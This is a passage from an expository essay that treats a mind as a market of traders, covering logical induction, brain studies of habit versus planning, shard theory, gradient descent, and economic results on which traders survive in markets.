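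Suppose first that there is only one other trader, T, with a fixed budget. The counterparty always places the opposite order. If T buys 2 shares at 30 cents, the counterparty sells 2 at that price, and the orders cancel. They would cancel at any price, even an absurd one.

If "1+1=2" stayed at 50 cents after its proof, a trader could buy a share every day, and the counterparty would lose whatever the trader gained. This would eventually exhaust any finite budget the counterparty had, so budgets rule out such absurd prices.

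T's gains against a logical inductor's prices are limited. If T runs out of money, it makes only finitely many trades, so its gains are finite. If T never runs out, its plausible losses stay within its budget, so unlimited gains would mean that T exploits the market, which the logical induction criterion forbids. If T's gains never exceed 7 dollars in any plausible world, a counterparty with a budget of 8 dollars can take the other side of every trade forever.

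The same argument covers all efficient traders together if their weights are small enough. Each trader's gains have a limit, but the limits may increase along the list. If later traders multiply their money faster than the weights shrink, the combined gains can be infinite even when the total budget is finite. We can avoid this by giving a trader less weight the more it could win at these particular prices. The combined gains then have a limit, and the counterparty needs only a budget above it.

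The theorem requires only that the weights fall fast enough, and many different counterparties would work. The counterparty described here cancels the other orders at any prices, so the market is compatible with the inductor's prices but does not explain why those prices came about. The theorem also does not imply that the inductor contains traders or keeps track of anyone's money.

Anyone whose beliefs met the logical induction criterion could be described as a market, but more than one market would fit. For example, halving the weight of every ordinary trader and the size of every order the counterparty places leaves all prices unchanged. An observer who knew the entire history of a mind's beliefs could not work out from it which parts were rich.

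## Why describe a mind as a market of traders, and does the evidence support it?

We can't tell from good beliefs alone that a mind works like a market, so the case for the comparison has to depend on how well it describes how people come to trust ideas, and on what researchers have found about learning in brains and artificial neural networks.

### Matching the market to a mind

The usual mapping looks like this:

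| In the market | In a mind |
|---|---|
| Trader | A theory, habit or rule of thumb |
| Price | Confidence in a statement |
| Profit | Credit for improving a belief before other parts did |
| Wealth | Trust that a part has earned so far |
| Entry of a new trader | A new idea |

Some people use the comparison to explain knowledge. They treat traders as scientific theories, with a trader's wealth representing how close its theory is to the truth. Others use it to explain behavior, and treat traders as learned impulses that compete over what to do next. LIA only produces prices, so an account of behavior also needs a rule that turns prices or wealth into actions.

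The comparison fits mathematical work well. There are 6,564,120,420 ways to arrange 20 pairs of parentheses so that each one closes properly. A computer could find this number by listing every arrangement, but a short formula gives it in a few dozen multiplications. In ordinary probability theory the formula adds nothing, because the definition already implies the answer. In a market, a trader that uses the formula can buy shares in the right answer while their price is low, before slower traders finish counting. Once other traders use the formula too, the price becomes accurate and the formula stops earning money.

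### What a fixed list of hypotheses leaves out

A textbook Bayesian reasoner starts with a complete list of rival hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every possible observation. Few scientific theories cover that much. The law of conservation of energy doesn't give the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and physicists don't consider this a flaw. A trader based on the law could bet on engines and collisions without betting on half-lives, and another trader could specialize in tides. Both could become rich, whereas Bayesian hypotheses exclude each other, so one can gain probability only if others lose it.

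A Bayesian could fix this by letting a hypothesis use the reasoner's overall probability wherever it makes no prediction of its own. This is equivalent to declining to bet in the Kelly market, where a bettor whose probability equals the price stakes nothing and keeps its money. But the hypothesis would then no longer make complete predictions by itself, because its probabilities would depend on what all the others predict.

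A fixed list can also keep a reasoner from settling on an opinion when every hypothesis on it is wrong. Abram Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020), an essay comparing logical induction with Bayesian updating, describes a reasoner who considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads one time in three or two times in three, but the coin is fair. The reasoner's odds between the hypotheses double with each head and halve with each tail. Whenever the counts of heads and tails are equal, the odds are even, and the next flip raises one hypothesis to a probability of 2/3. The counts for a fair coin become equal infinitely often, so the reasoner's opinion never settles.

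A Kelly market with only these two bettors would swing in the same way, because wealth in such a market follows Bayes' rule. A market that admits newcomers can do better. Suppose a third bettor joins and always gives heads a probability of 50%. Its money typically grows about 6% per flip relative to the geometric average of the other two bettors' money. Even if it started with a millionth of the total, it would hold most of the money after a few hundred flips.

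*Radical Probabilism* argues that nobody can list every possibility, so a Bayesian can't always avoid this problem by including the right hypothesis, such as a fair coin, from the start. It uses rock-paper-scissors as an example. If two players each had a perfect model of the other, each could predict the other's move and choose the move that beats it, but they can't both win. Any reasoner in a world with equally capable reasoners must therefore leave something out. Bayesians can still aim to find the best of the hypotheses they have, but in the coin example no single hypothesis is best.

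The market also allows changes of mind that come from thinking and not from new observations. Radical probabilism, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey began to develop in the 1950s, permits this too. Standard updating assumes that a person becomes certain of what they observe and keeps all their conditional probabilities the same. A Dutch book argument supports this rule, but it assumes that the bookmaker knows in advance how the person will update. People often can't predict how a surprising proof will change their beliefs. *Radical Probabilism* treats logical induction as a specific version of Jeffrey's view, in which individual changes can be almost arbitrary but beliefs must eventually settle.

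### Evidence that came before the theory

By 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists count this as strong support for the theory. In a logical inductor, a trader that used general relativity would gain no wealth from this success, because the statement about Mercury's orbit would already have cost about 1 dollar by 1915, and a trader can't profit by buying something at its full value.

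Bayesians can test a new theory on old observations by working out what probability the theory would have assigned to them. But the theory's inventor has already seen those observations and may have built them in. Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian reasoning that considers every computable hypothesis, guards against this by halving a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit it contains. If a theory uses one bit to store the result of a past coin flip, it "predicts" that flip with certainty, which doubles its odds against a theory that assigned the result 50%, but the penalty for the extra bit cancels the gain.

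Scientists can't measure a theory's complexity exactly, because applying the theory usually takes further assumptions, and its inventor can hide much of the complexity there. In practice, they give some credit for old evidence and more for predictions made in advance. A market could do something similar by giving each new trader a starting grant based on how it would have done in the past, reduced if its inventor probably tailored it to the data. The total of all grants would have to stay finite, or LIA's guarantee would fail. Calculating exactly how a new trader would have done would also require rerunning the whole market, because its orders would have changed past prices.

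LIA already has a more roundabout solution. Before anyone has found a theory, a trader can bet that a method of finding theories will lead to good forecasts. If the method later turns up a theory that fits the old data, the trader can back that theory with money it has already made. This works only if the trader can specify the method precisely enough beforehand, so it favors theories that other people could derive and check, and does little for a hunch that nobody could have described in advance.

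### Revised theories, and traders with no theory

In the 1840s, Uranus was deviating from the orbit Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to its calculated position. The amended account of the solar system retained the credibility Newton's theory had built up over 150 years.

In LIA, a revised program is a separate trader further down the list, with far less starting weight than the original. A trader can keep its wealth while revising its forecasts, but only through revisions that its own program can produce. The algorithm could be changed to let traders pass wealth to improved versions of themselves or invest in one another. Investment would also let a trader combine existing ideas without working them out again. But a trader's wealth would then depend partly on who had funded it, so it would be a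 less reliable measure of the trader's own record.

Many traders contain no theory, like the program that buys "A" and "not A" when their combined price is too low. People also have skills of this kind, and may catch a ball by reflex without any belief about its trajectory. In the long run, the largest profits probably go to traders with insights that others lack, but the proof that LIA works doesn't establish this. Even when a trader contains a good theory, its wealth also depends on how it bets.

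### Why wealth is a poor measure of truth

If one theory is close to the truth, a slight variation on it can be just as close. Wealth is different, because two traders can't hold the same dollar. In the earlier Kelly market example, Ann has half the money and Cal has a fifth. Suppose we replace Ann with 100 bettors who split her money equally and whose probabilities are all very close to hers. The price hardly changes, since the group has as much influence as Ann had. But Cal is now 40 times as rich as any of them, even if they are all nearly right.

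Adding up the wealth of similar traders might solve this, but it requires deciding which traders count as similar, and that depends on the question. Newton's theory and general relativity give almost identical forecasts for a falling apple but different ones for Mercury's orbit.

A trader can also end up richer than a better forecaster by disagreeing with the market where the market is wrong. Suppose a market assigns the true answer a probability of 90% on each of 99 questions, but only 10% on one more. One trader agrees with the market on every question, so it neither gains nor loses money. Another assigns the true answer 80% on each of the 99 questions and 90% on the last. The first trader forecasts better overall, with a total log loss of 12.7 against 22.2. But if the second trader bets only on the last question, using the Kelly formula to size its bet, it multiplies its money by nine.

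This depends on traders being free to skip questions. If the dissenting bettor had to bet on all 100 questions, its small errors would leave it with less than a ten-thousandth of its starting money. In a Kelly market where everyone starts with equal wealth and bets on everything, ranking the bettors by wealth gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The freedom to specialize makes traders more like real theories than Bayesian hypotheses are, but it also means that a trader's wealth need not match its overall accuracy. Wealth better measures what a trader has added to the market's prices, and a theory that everybody already accepts adds nothing to them.

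Even perfect forecasts would not show that a theory is true. Ancient astronomers described the planets as moving on circles upon circles around the Earth, and with enough circles this system can match the observed positions as closely as anyone likes. A trader using it could become rich while being wrong about how the planets move. A trader could also become rich by copying tables of correct results from a physics book without any of the reasoning behind them.

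A mind may only need to know how far to rely on explicit models of a subject, as opposed to habits and traditions that have worked before for reasons nobody understands. If so, it doesn't need to rank its theories by truth. Habit is often safer when the best models are poor, but it makes sense to follow very good models even to strange conclusions. Several models can deserve this trust at once, so trusting one more doesn't require trusting another less.

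### Habits and planning in the brain

Neuroscientists have studied a similar choice. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* reviews this research and explains that the brain seems to have at least two systems for learning which actions are worth taking. A model-based system learns what each action leads to and searches ahead for a good plan. A model-free system learns a value for each action by trial and error and repeats the action with the highest value. Planning takes more computation, but it adapts at once when circumstances change. The two systems usually agree, but when they don't, something has to determine which one controls behavior.

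Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that one system plans, another relies on stored values, and the less uncertain of the two takes control. Their mathematical model accounts for earlier experiments. In a typical experiment, rats learn to press a lever for food, which researchers then make unappealing. Rats with moderate training press less, as a planner would, but rats with long training often keep pressing. The model explains this by how uncertainty changes with experience. Planning is more accurate at first because it makes better use of a little data, while stored values become dependable only after many trials. Daw and colleagues call this a Bayesian principle of arbitration, under which each system operates when it should be most accurate.

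Nearly a decade later, Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty looked for such a mechanism in people in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning* (2014). Their participants made two choices in a row to reach a token that could be worth money. The researchers varied how predictable the consequences of each choice were and whether every token paid out or only those of one color. Lee and colleagues found evidence that control shifts by degrees between the model-based and model-free systems, depending on how reliable each one's predictions are.

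Reliability in these models is a running average of recent errors. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, which borrows the measure from Lee and colleagues, gives the formulas. If δ is the error on the latest trial and Ω is the average so far, then after each trial

Ω changes by η × (|δ| − Ω), and reliability = (δ_max − Ω) / δ_max.

Here η is a learning rate and δ_max is the largest possible error, which is 1 in the model. The average is a convenient substitute for a full calculation of uncertainty, which would require a probability distribution over values.

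Reliability behaves very differently from wealth. Suppose η is 0.2, and one system has made no errors for a thousand trials while the other has been as wrong as possible. Their reliabilities are 1 and about 0. If their performance then reverses for five trials, their reliabilities become 0.33 and 0.67, so the second system now rates higher. A Kelly bettor's wealth depends on its whole record, and a trader in LIA that had lost so heavily would have few copies left. Reliability also has no fixed total, so both systems can be highly reliable at the same time, and only a system's share of control grows at the other's expense.

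Later studies found these brain signals again. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (2019) found that activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, a region toward the side of the front of the brain, tracked the reliability of both systems. The two signals had an average correlation below 0.3, so the region wasn't merely responding to how hard each trial was for both systems. Its activity most closely followed the reliability of whichever system was more reliable on that trial. Task complexity, as well as reliability, affected how people divided control between the systems. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* used a similar model with 63 people and scanned 28 of them. It again found that activity in the insula and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex tracked errors in predicting what happens next, while activity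 in the ventral striatum tracked errors in predicting reward.

Similar mechanisms may operate in other kinds of learning. In *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, people could learn from their own results or by watching somebody else. They generally favored whichever source was more reliable, but their strategies differed, and this tendency was strongest among those whose behavior best fitted the arbitration model. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* found activity in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex that overlapped with the region Lee and colleagues had identified.

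Results like those of that last experiment are hard to use as evidence for a market. The experiment used a model of arbitration as Bayesian inference, in which more precise sources of information count for more. Wealth in a Kelly market also follows Bayes' rule, so both accounts would predict that control shifts toward the better forecaster. To tell them apart, researchers would need to find something specific to the market, such as a part that grows stronger only by making others weaker, or one that never recovers after its losses reach a limit.

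### Mixtures of experts

Some models of the brain go beyond two systems. A mixture of experts contains several learners, each with its own view of the task, and combines their recommendations with weights that change over time. *Value signals guide abstraction during learning* uses one in which each expert represents the task differently. It averages each expert's squared prediction errors, with more emphasis on recent ones. If E_j is this average for expert j, the expert's weight in the next decision is proportional to

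exp(−c × E_j),

where c determines how sharply the weights respond to errors.

The formula comes close to a Kelly market. The weights would equal the wealth of Kelly bettors who started with equal shares if we added up all past squared errors instead of averaging them, and if each expert's forecast were a bell curve of the same width around its best guess. But averaging greatly limits how far apart the weights can get. If no error exceeds 1, then E_j lies between 0 and 1, and the best expert can never have more than e^c times the weight of the worst, or about 20 times when c = 3, however long the record. The result is more like the market in which everyone bets a fifth of the Kelly amount.

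Researchers also disagree about what gives a system its influence. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* modeled monkeys that could learn either which picture led to a reward or which movement did. It compared models with a fixed balance between these two kinds of learning against models that adjusted the balance on every trial according to each system's reliability, which it defined in four ways. One definition used the size of recent errors, and the others used the value of the chosen option, the difference in value between the options, and the sum of their values. A system can score well on any of the last three by predicting large rewards or large differences, even if its predictions are wrong. In a market, this would be like paying traders for bold forecasts before anyone had checked them.

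Influence can also come from saving effort. According to *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis*, a mixture in the brain may include "nonexperts", such as a tendency to repeat the last action, which learn nothing about rewards. The brain might give these more weight when time or energy is short, and less to a better forecaster that takes too much computation. In LIA, by contrast, computing time doesn't affect a trader's profit, so a quick trader and a slow one that place the same orders earn the same amount.

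### Shards that bid for plans

Shard theory applies a similar idea to values. The AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it to explain how people come to want things. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, defines shards as influences on decisions that rewards have formed and particular situations activate. For example, when a friend smiles at a joke, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to telling it. Repeated rewards like this form a shard that favors spending time with friends and becomes active when there is an opportunity to do so.

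The theory uses the language of bidding to explain how shards affect plans. A baby first learns to grab juice that is in front of it. If it happens to turn around, sees juice and drinks it, the reward also makes it more likely to turn around when juice is behind it. Once the baby can form simple plans, thinking of juice activates the juice shard, which makes plans that lead to juice more likely. Pope and Turner describe this as the shard bidding for those plans. A liking for friendly adults may favor a different plan, and the baby has to settle on one, because if it keeps turning back and forth it reaches neither the juice nor the adults.

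A juice shard that loses often enough can fade away, much as a trader can lose its money. But nothing is deducted from a shard when it bids, whereas a winning bidder in a real auction has to pay and has less left for the next bid. A shard that gets its way and brings about a reward becomes stronger, and no budget limits how many plans it can support. Its influence also depends on the situation. A person's fear of snakes may affect none of their decisions for a year, then override everything else as soon as they see one.

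A common description of the lamprey, an eel-like fish, has the same features. Different regions of its brain promote different actions, such as fleeing, mating or attaching to a rock. A structure called the striatum receives their signals and releases the action with the strongest signal, while the others stay blocked. The signal for fleeing is strong when a predator is near and weak otherwise. These signals compete and could be called bids, but their strength depends on what is happening now, not on money the regions have saved.

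Critics of shard theory object that it leaves out the most important step, which is how simple reflexes become the shards that, in some accounts, negotiate with each other like agents. Pope and Turner compare the reflexes' pursuit of goals to that of bacteria or thermostats. Describing the mind as a market doesn't explain this step either, because LIA's traders can be as simple as a thermostat or as complex as any efficient program, and nothing in the algorithm makes a simple trader grow into a complex one.

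Many people feel, when they look inward, that parts of them compete. In an interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, Pope advised against taking such impressions literally. A chatbot's description of how it thinks is often wrong, but it can still be useful evidence about how the chatbot works. Pope sees the same limits in people, who observe their thoughts at one moment but not the learning that produced them.

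### Does training move influence as a market would?

Pope also argued on AXRP that brains learn much as modern AI systems do, mostly by predicting what they will sense next, with rewards playing a smaller part. If that is right, artificial networks are a good place to test the comparison between minds and markets, because researchers can inspect every step of their training. Turner and others later found that a network trained to solve mazes headed for different targets in different situations, and that they could partly redirect it by changing a few of its internal signals. This supports the idea that a trained network can contain several influences on its behavior, but it doesn't show how those influences gained their strength.

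Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each internal setting a little in the direction that reduces the error. In a simple case we can compare this directly with a market. Suppose a network mixes the forecasts of several experts. Expert i has a score, and its weight g_i is proportional to e raised to that score, with all the weights adding up to 1. Let p_i be the probability that expert i gave to what happened, and p the probability that the mixture gave to it. If the error is log loss, a step of gradient descent changes the expert's score by

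η × g_i × (p_i/p − 1),

where η is again the learning rate. In the Kelly market, the logarithm of a bettor's wealth changes by ln(p_i/p). Both changes are positive exactly when the expert gave the outcome more probability than the group did.

But the gradient has an extra factor of g_i, so experts with little weight learn slowly. If the experts are Ann, Ben and Cal, their weights start at 50%, 30% and 20%. If the event happens and the learning rate is 1, the weights become about 57%, 26% and 16%, compared with 70%, 23% and 6% in the market.

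The gap is far larger when the better expert starts with very little weight. Suppose one expert always gives the actual outcome 80%, another always gives it 40%, and the better one starts with a millionth of the other's weight. In a Kelly market, the ratio of its weight to the other's doubles every round, so it catches up after 20 rounds. With gradient descent at the same learning rate, it needs about 500,000 rounds. A network that learned only in this way would be very slow to give much weight to a good new idea.

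Most networks don't have separate experts with weights that add up to 1. Their parts usually add their contributions together. Suppose the correct output is 1, and two equally good parts add their strengths to produce it. If both start at zero, gradient descent raises them together until each supplies 0.5. If one starts at 0.8 and the other at zero, each gains 0.1, so they end at 0.9 and 0.1. Learning stops there because the error is gone, just as a trader can no longer profit once the price is right. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. After an animal learns that a tone predicts a shock, a light that then always appears with the tone before the shock causes little fear by itself.

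In this example, the two parts have no budgets and share no fixed supply of money, so both can gain strength at once. If a part keeps making things worse, gradient descent reduces its strength, and can push it below zero, rather than shutting it down. A part that always points the wrong way then becomes useful, because the network does the opposite of its output. In LIA, such a part would go bankrupt, and a different trader would have to make the profitable bets against it.

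Gradient descent also changes the parts themselves. In the mixture of experts, it improves each expert's forecasts as well as adjusting its weight, and a revised expert keeps the influence it had before. Training therefore handles the revision of theories more naturally than LIA does. But after many revisions, little may remain of the part that earned the influence, so it is harder to say whose record that influence reflects.

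In a neural network, influence can shift even when every forecast is already right. Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks the network's settings slightly at each step. Small networks that learn arithmetic sometimes memorize their training examples first and begin to solve new problems only much later, an effect called grokking. One explanation is that the general method needs smaller settings to produce the same answers, so weight decay gradually shifts the network from memorization toward it. In a market, two traders with the same correct forecasts would have nothing to win from each other, so their shares of the money would not change.

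## What happens to prices and survival when traders have goals of their own?

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues does not specify what traders want, and its traders spend money only on shares. To represent parts of a mind that care about different things, traders need goals. A value-carrying trader prefers some outcomes for their own sake and wants money because it helps bring them about. Its bets depend on both what it expects and when it needs money, and it cannot bet with money it has spent on its goals.

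### Bets that mix need with belief

People insure their houses without expecting a fire. They pay more for the policy than the average payout because they would need money far more after a fire than without one. Economists call a bet placed for this reason a hedge.

Suppose one trader cares only about a garden, and a dollar does three times as much for the garden in a drought as in a normal year. This trader and an ordinary Kelly bettor start with 1 dollar each, and both think a drought is 50% likely. The Kelly bettor stakes 50 cents on each outcome. If the garden trader looks one year ahead and has logarithmic utility, it gives droughts three times the weight, so it stakes 75 cents on a drought and 25 cents against. A Kelly bettor who thought a drought was 75% likely would place the same bets. Since the two traders have equal wealth, a drought share costs 62.5 cents, although both think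 a drought is only 50% likely.

*Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) uses the general rule behind this. If traders can bet on every outcome, each one trades until the price of each outcome is proportional to the trader's probability for it times the benefit of an extra dollar if it happens. After the bets above, the garden trader will have $1.20 in a drought and 67 cents otherwise. An extra dollar would then be worth 3/1.20 = 2.5 in a drought and 1/0.67 = 1.5 otherwise, which matches the price ratio of 62.5 to 37.5. Someone who sees only the bets can't separate the trader's beliefs from its needs. Staking 75% on a drought fits a belief of 50% with triple the need, a belief of 75% with no special need, or a belief of 90% with a third of the need.

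Traders' hedges can also cancel out. If the Kelly bettor had instead needed money three times as much in normal years as in droughts, it would have staked 25% on a drought, and the price would have been 50 cents. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), a survey of work on which traders survive in markets, states that prices equal beliefs when all traders agree on the probabilities, their total wealth is the same in every outcome, and the benefit of money depends only on how much a trader has. If a drought halved total wealth, traders with logarithmic utility who all thought a drought 50% likely would pay 67 cents for a drought share.

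The garden trader's protection costs it money. If the two traders repeat their bets every year, then after ten droughts and ten normal years the garden trader has about 6 cents for every dollar the other has, and the price has fallen to about 51 cents. The distortion fades because the trader with a goal of its own has lost most of its money.

LIA's guarantee doesn't depend on why traders trade. A hedger is one more program that may lose money, and other programs can profit by selling it overpriced shares. But if both traders in the example cared about the garden, the price would stay at 75 cents because neither would sell for less. In a mind made only of value-carrying parts, needs shared by most parts could therefore permanently distort beliefs. If most parts needed resources above all in emergencies, the mind would overestimate the probability of emergencies and might seem pessimistic.

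### How attitudes to risk change the price

Even when traders have no special needs, their beliefs can combine in different ways depending on how much they gain from extra money. Storkey (2011), in *Machine Learning Markets*, worked this out for markets of programs that each have a belief and a utility function for money. Storkey, Millin and Geras (2012), in *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets*, added isoelastic utility, a family of functions that includes the logarithm. Traders with isoelastic utility bet in proportion to their wealth, and their caution is measured by a number η, which is 1 for a Kelly bettor and higher for more cautious traders.

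Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have wealth of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The prices are as follows.

| Utility of all three traders | How the market combines their beliefs | Price of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with no debt allowed | Median, weighted by wealth | 50 cents |
| Logarithmic (Kelly) | Mean, weighted by wealth | 64 cents |
| Isoelastic, η = 10 | Close to a geometric mean, weighted by wealth | 69 cents |
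| Exponential | Geometric mean, ignoring wealth | 57 cents |

A trader with linear utility bets all its wealth on whichever side is cheaper relative to the probability it assigns, so its confidence affects only which side it picks. If Ann raised her probability from 90% to 99%, the price would stay at 50 cents, whereas in the Kelly market it would rise to 68.5 cents.

Very cautious isoelastic traders bet as if their own probabilities were close to the market price. As a result, the price is low for any outcome that a rich trader considers unlikely. Ann thinks there is only a 10% chance that the event won't happen, so the price of the event is higher than in the Kelly market.

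Traders with exponential utility have the constant absolute risk aversion mentioned earlier, so their wealth doesn't affect the price, but their number does. If two traders with Ann's beliefs replaced her and split her money, the price would rise from 57 to 68 cents. In the Kelly market and other isoelastic markets, the split would change nothing. A theory of mind that weights parts by their wealth therefore assumes something about how those parts value wealth.

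A market can depart from the Kelly average without forecasting worse. Storkey, Millin and Geras ran markets of trained classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, and gave the traders different levels of caution. These markets outperformed random forests, a strong standard method for combining many classifiers, on several standard tests, and generally did better than markets of traders with logarithmic utility. But the researchers could choose levels of caution that suited the task. In a mind, each part's attitude to risk would come from what it cares about, and nothing ensures that the resulting mixture forecasts well.

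### The market selection hypothesis

Economists have long studied whether markets transfer wealth to those who make the best decisions. In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that businesses that act as if they maximize returns will prosper and expand, while others lose resources. He concluded that economists may treat firms as maximizers whether or not managers do the calculations. Armen Alchian had made a more careful version of the argument in 1950. He noted that what it means to maximize profit is unclear under uncertainty, and that survival depends on doing better than rivals.

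In the 1960s Paul Cootner and Eugene Fama applied similar reasoning to investors. Cootner argued that people who forecast prices better than average accumulate wealth, which gives their forecasts more weight and moves prices closer to true values. This is the market selection hypothesis, the economic counterpart of the claim that parts of a mind gain influence by predicting well. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, note that people often mistakenly credit the hypothesis to Friedman.

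But pursuing a goal and surviving can require different behavior. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that firms that maximize the expected value of their future dividends, with later dividends counting for less, will almost surely fail eventually, while firms following other rules have a chance of lasting forever.

In 1992, Blume and Easley found a similar gap for investors. They showed that if all traders save the same fraction of their wealth, those who maximize expected log wealth with accurate beliefs end up with all the money. If nobody follows that rule, the most accurate forecaster may lose. Suppose a coin is fair, but a share of heads costs 45 cents because nearly all the money belongs to a Kelly bettor who gives heads 45%. A newcomer knows the coin is fair but takes bigger risks than Kelly's formula recommends, with η = 1/3. It stakes about 60% of its money on heads, which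 is farther from the right fraction, 50%, than its rival's 45%. At these prices, its wealth shrinks by about 1.5% a round relative to its rival's.

In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) let traders choose how much to save and showed that, among traders who discount the future at the same rate, those who predict accurately prosper and drive out the others, whether or not they have logarithmic utility. Blume and Easley (2006) extended this result to a much wider class of economies and examined the case where some traders are more patient than others.

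### The survival index

Their result applies to complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible outcome, and to economies whose total resources stay within fixed bounds. If each round is an independent draw with the same probabilities, a trader's prospects depend on its survival index,

s = ln(β) − I.

Here β is the trader's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a benefit in the next round is worth compared with the same benefit now. A trader with logarithmic utility spends the fraction 1 − β of its wealth each round and bets the rest. I is the relative entropy of the truth from the trader's beliefs,

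I = the sum, over all outcomes, of q × ln(q/p),

where q is the true probability of an outcome and p is the trader's probability for it. This is the trader's average extra log loss per round compared with someone who knows the true probabilities. It is zero if the trader's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise.

If another trader has a higher index, a trader vanishes, which means that the amount it can spend shrinks toward zero.

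For example, suppose A and B bet on a fair coin. A knows the odds and has a discount factor of 0.95, so its index is ln(0.95) − 0 = −0.051. B believes that heads has a probability of 0.62, so its relative entropy is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.62) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.38) = 0.030.

But B has a discount factor of 0.99, so its index is −0.010 − 0.030 = −0.040. This is higher than A's, so B takes over even though its forecasts are worse.

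Suppose both traders have logarithmic utility and start with 100 dollars each. In the first round, the price of heads is then about 56 cents, the average of their probabilities weighted by the amounts they bet.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Spends on its goals | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| Bets on heads | $47.50 | $61.38 |
| Bets on tails | $47.50 | $37.62 |
| Has after heads | $84.64 | $109.37 |
| Has after tails | $108.26 | $85.74 |

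A is the better forecaster, so on average it wins about $1.45 from B, but it has also spent $4 more than B. After one head and one tail, B's wealth has grown by about 2.3% relative to A's. The price of heads approaches 62 cents in the long run and never returns to 50.

This takes time. After 400 rounds, B typically has about 100 times as much money as A, but A still has about a one in six chance of being ahead. After 4,000 rounds, that chance is about one in 700.

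If B gave heads more than about 64.1%, its patience would no longer make up for its error, and A would have the higher index and take over. Exactly at that threshold, the indices would be equal and neither trader would vanish. Each would hold nearly all the money at some times and almost none at others, and the price would keep moving between their two beliefs.

### Why attitudes to risk drop out

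The proof compares the marginal utilities of A and B, meaning the benefit each would get from spending one more dollar. It multiplies each trader's marginal utility after round t by β^t and by the probability that trader gave to everything that happened in the first t rounds. In a complete market, trade makes the ratio of A's product to B's the same after every history.

B discounts the future less, and this outweighs the lower probability it gives to what actually happens. To keep the ratio constant, A's marginal utility must grow relative to B's by about 1.2% a round on average. B can never spend more than the whole supply, which is limited, so its marginal utility can't fall to zero. A's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if A's spending approaches zero. This is true whatever the shapes of the utility functions, which affect only how quickly A's spending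 falls.

The argument fails if the supply can grow forever, because B's marginal utility could then fall toward zero. For isoelastic traders in a steadily growing economy, Blume and Easley add (1 − η) × g to the index, where g is the growth rate of the logarithm of total resources. Suppose the supply grows 3% a round, B has logarithmic utility, and A has η = 1/2. A's index rises to about −0.037 while B's stays at −0.040, so A now takes over. A's marginal utility falls more slowly than B's as they get richer, so A is more willing to save for later rounds, when there is more to spend.

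The shape of a trader's utility function also affects its survival when total wealth is bounded, if there are enough traders. *Market selection in large economies* (2019) points out that a trader with an infinitesimal share can still grow without limit relative to its starting size. This would matter for a model of mind with a vast number of tiny parts.

### Equal patience is still demanding

If all traders are equally patient, the index depends only on accuracy, but even a trader whose forecasts become accurate in the long run may not survive. Suppose two Bayesian traders both learn the true probabilities, but one has to estimate two unknown numbers and the other only one. The trader estimating two learns more slowly, so its wealth relative to the other's shrinks toward zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds.

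Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, express this in terms of regret, which measures how far a trader's log wealth falls short of what the best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight. They prove that a trader survives only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some constant. A trader using a learning method whose average regret per round falls to zero can still vanish, because its total regret keeps growing. This happens when it competes with a Bayesian whose finite list of hypotheses includes the truth. If the truth is missing from the list, the Bayesian vanishes instead. These markets leave out spending, so the results cover only forecasting and betting.

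In the long run, differences in patience affect wealth more than differences in learning speed. A constant gap between two traders' discount factors multiplies their relative wealth by the same factor every round, while the slower learner's disadvantage grows only like √t. A slower learner that is even slightly more patient would therefore eventually overtake a faster one.

Selection alone also can't make prices more accurate than every trader. If one trader has the highest index, prices converge to that trader's beliefs, whether or not they are accurate. According to *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, prices can become more accurate than the most accurate trader if traders learn from one another by adjusting their beliefs toward the market price. *The Market Organism* rules out such learning to isolate the effect of selection, but LIA's traders can learn this way because they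 see all past prices.

### When some bets are unavailable

An accurate trader drives out an inaccurate one by betting against it. In an incomplete market, the necessary bet may not exist.

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* gives an example with two equally patient traders who can save only by buying one asset, which always returns 2 dollars for each dollar invested. One trader knows this, while the other always expects 3 dollars. Under their utility function, they save more when they expect a higher return, so the realist saves a quarter of its wealth each round and the optimist saves three eighths. Both earn the same actual return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the realist's grows by half each round. If they start with equal wealth, the realist has only about 2.5% of their combined wealth after nine rounds.

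The realist cannot profit from the optimist's mistake. If traders could also buy a share that paid only when the asset returned 3 dollars, the realist could sell such shares to the optimist and keep the money every time. Blume and Easley report that in a more complicated version of the example, adding the missing bets makes the optimist vanish.

Coury and Sciubba show that the problem is widespread in incomplete markets. When there are fewer assets than outcomes, many different beliefs can lead a trader to place the same orders. If one of these beliefs allows the trader to survive, so do the others, and some of them are false. They also construct markets in which a trader survives and its false beliefs affect prices even though it is less accurate and less patient than its rival, a result that no index based on patience and accuracy alone could predict.

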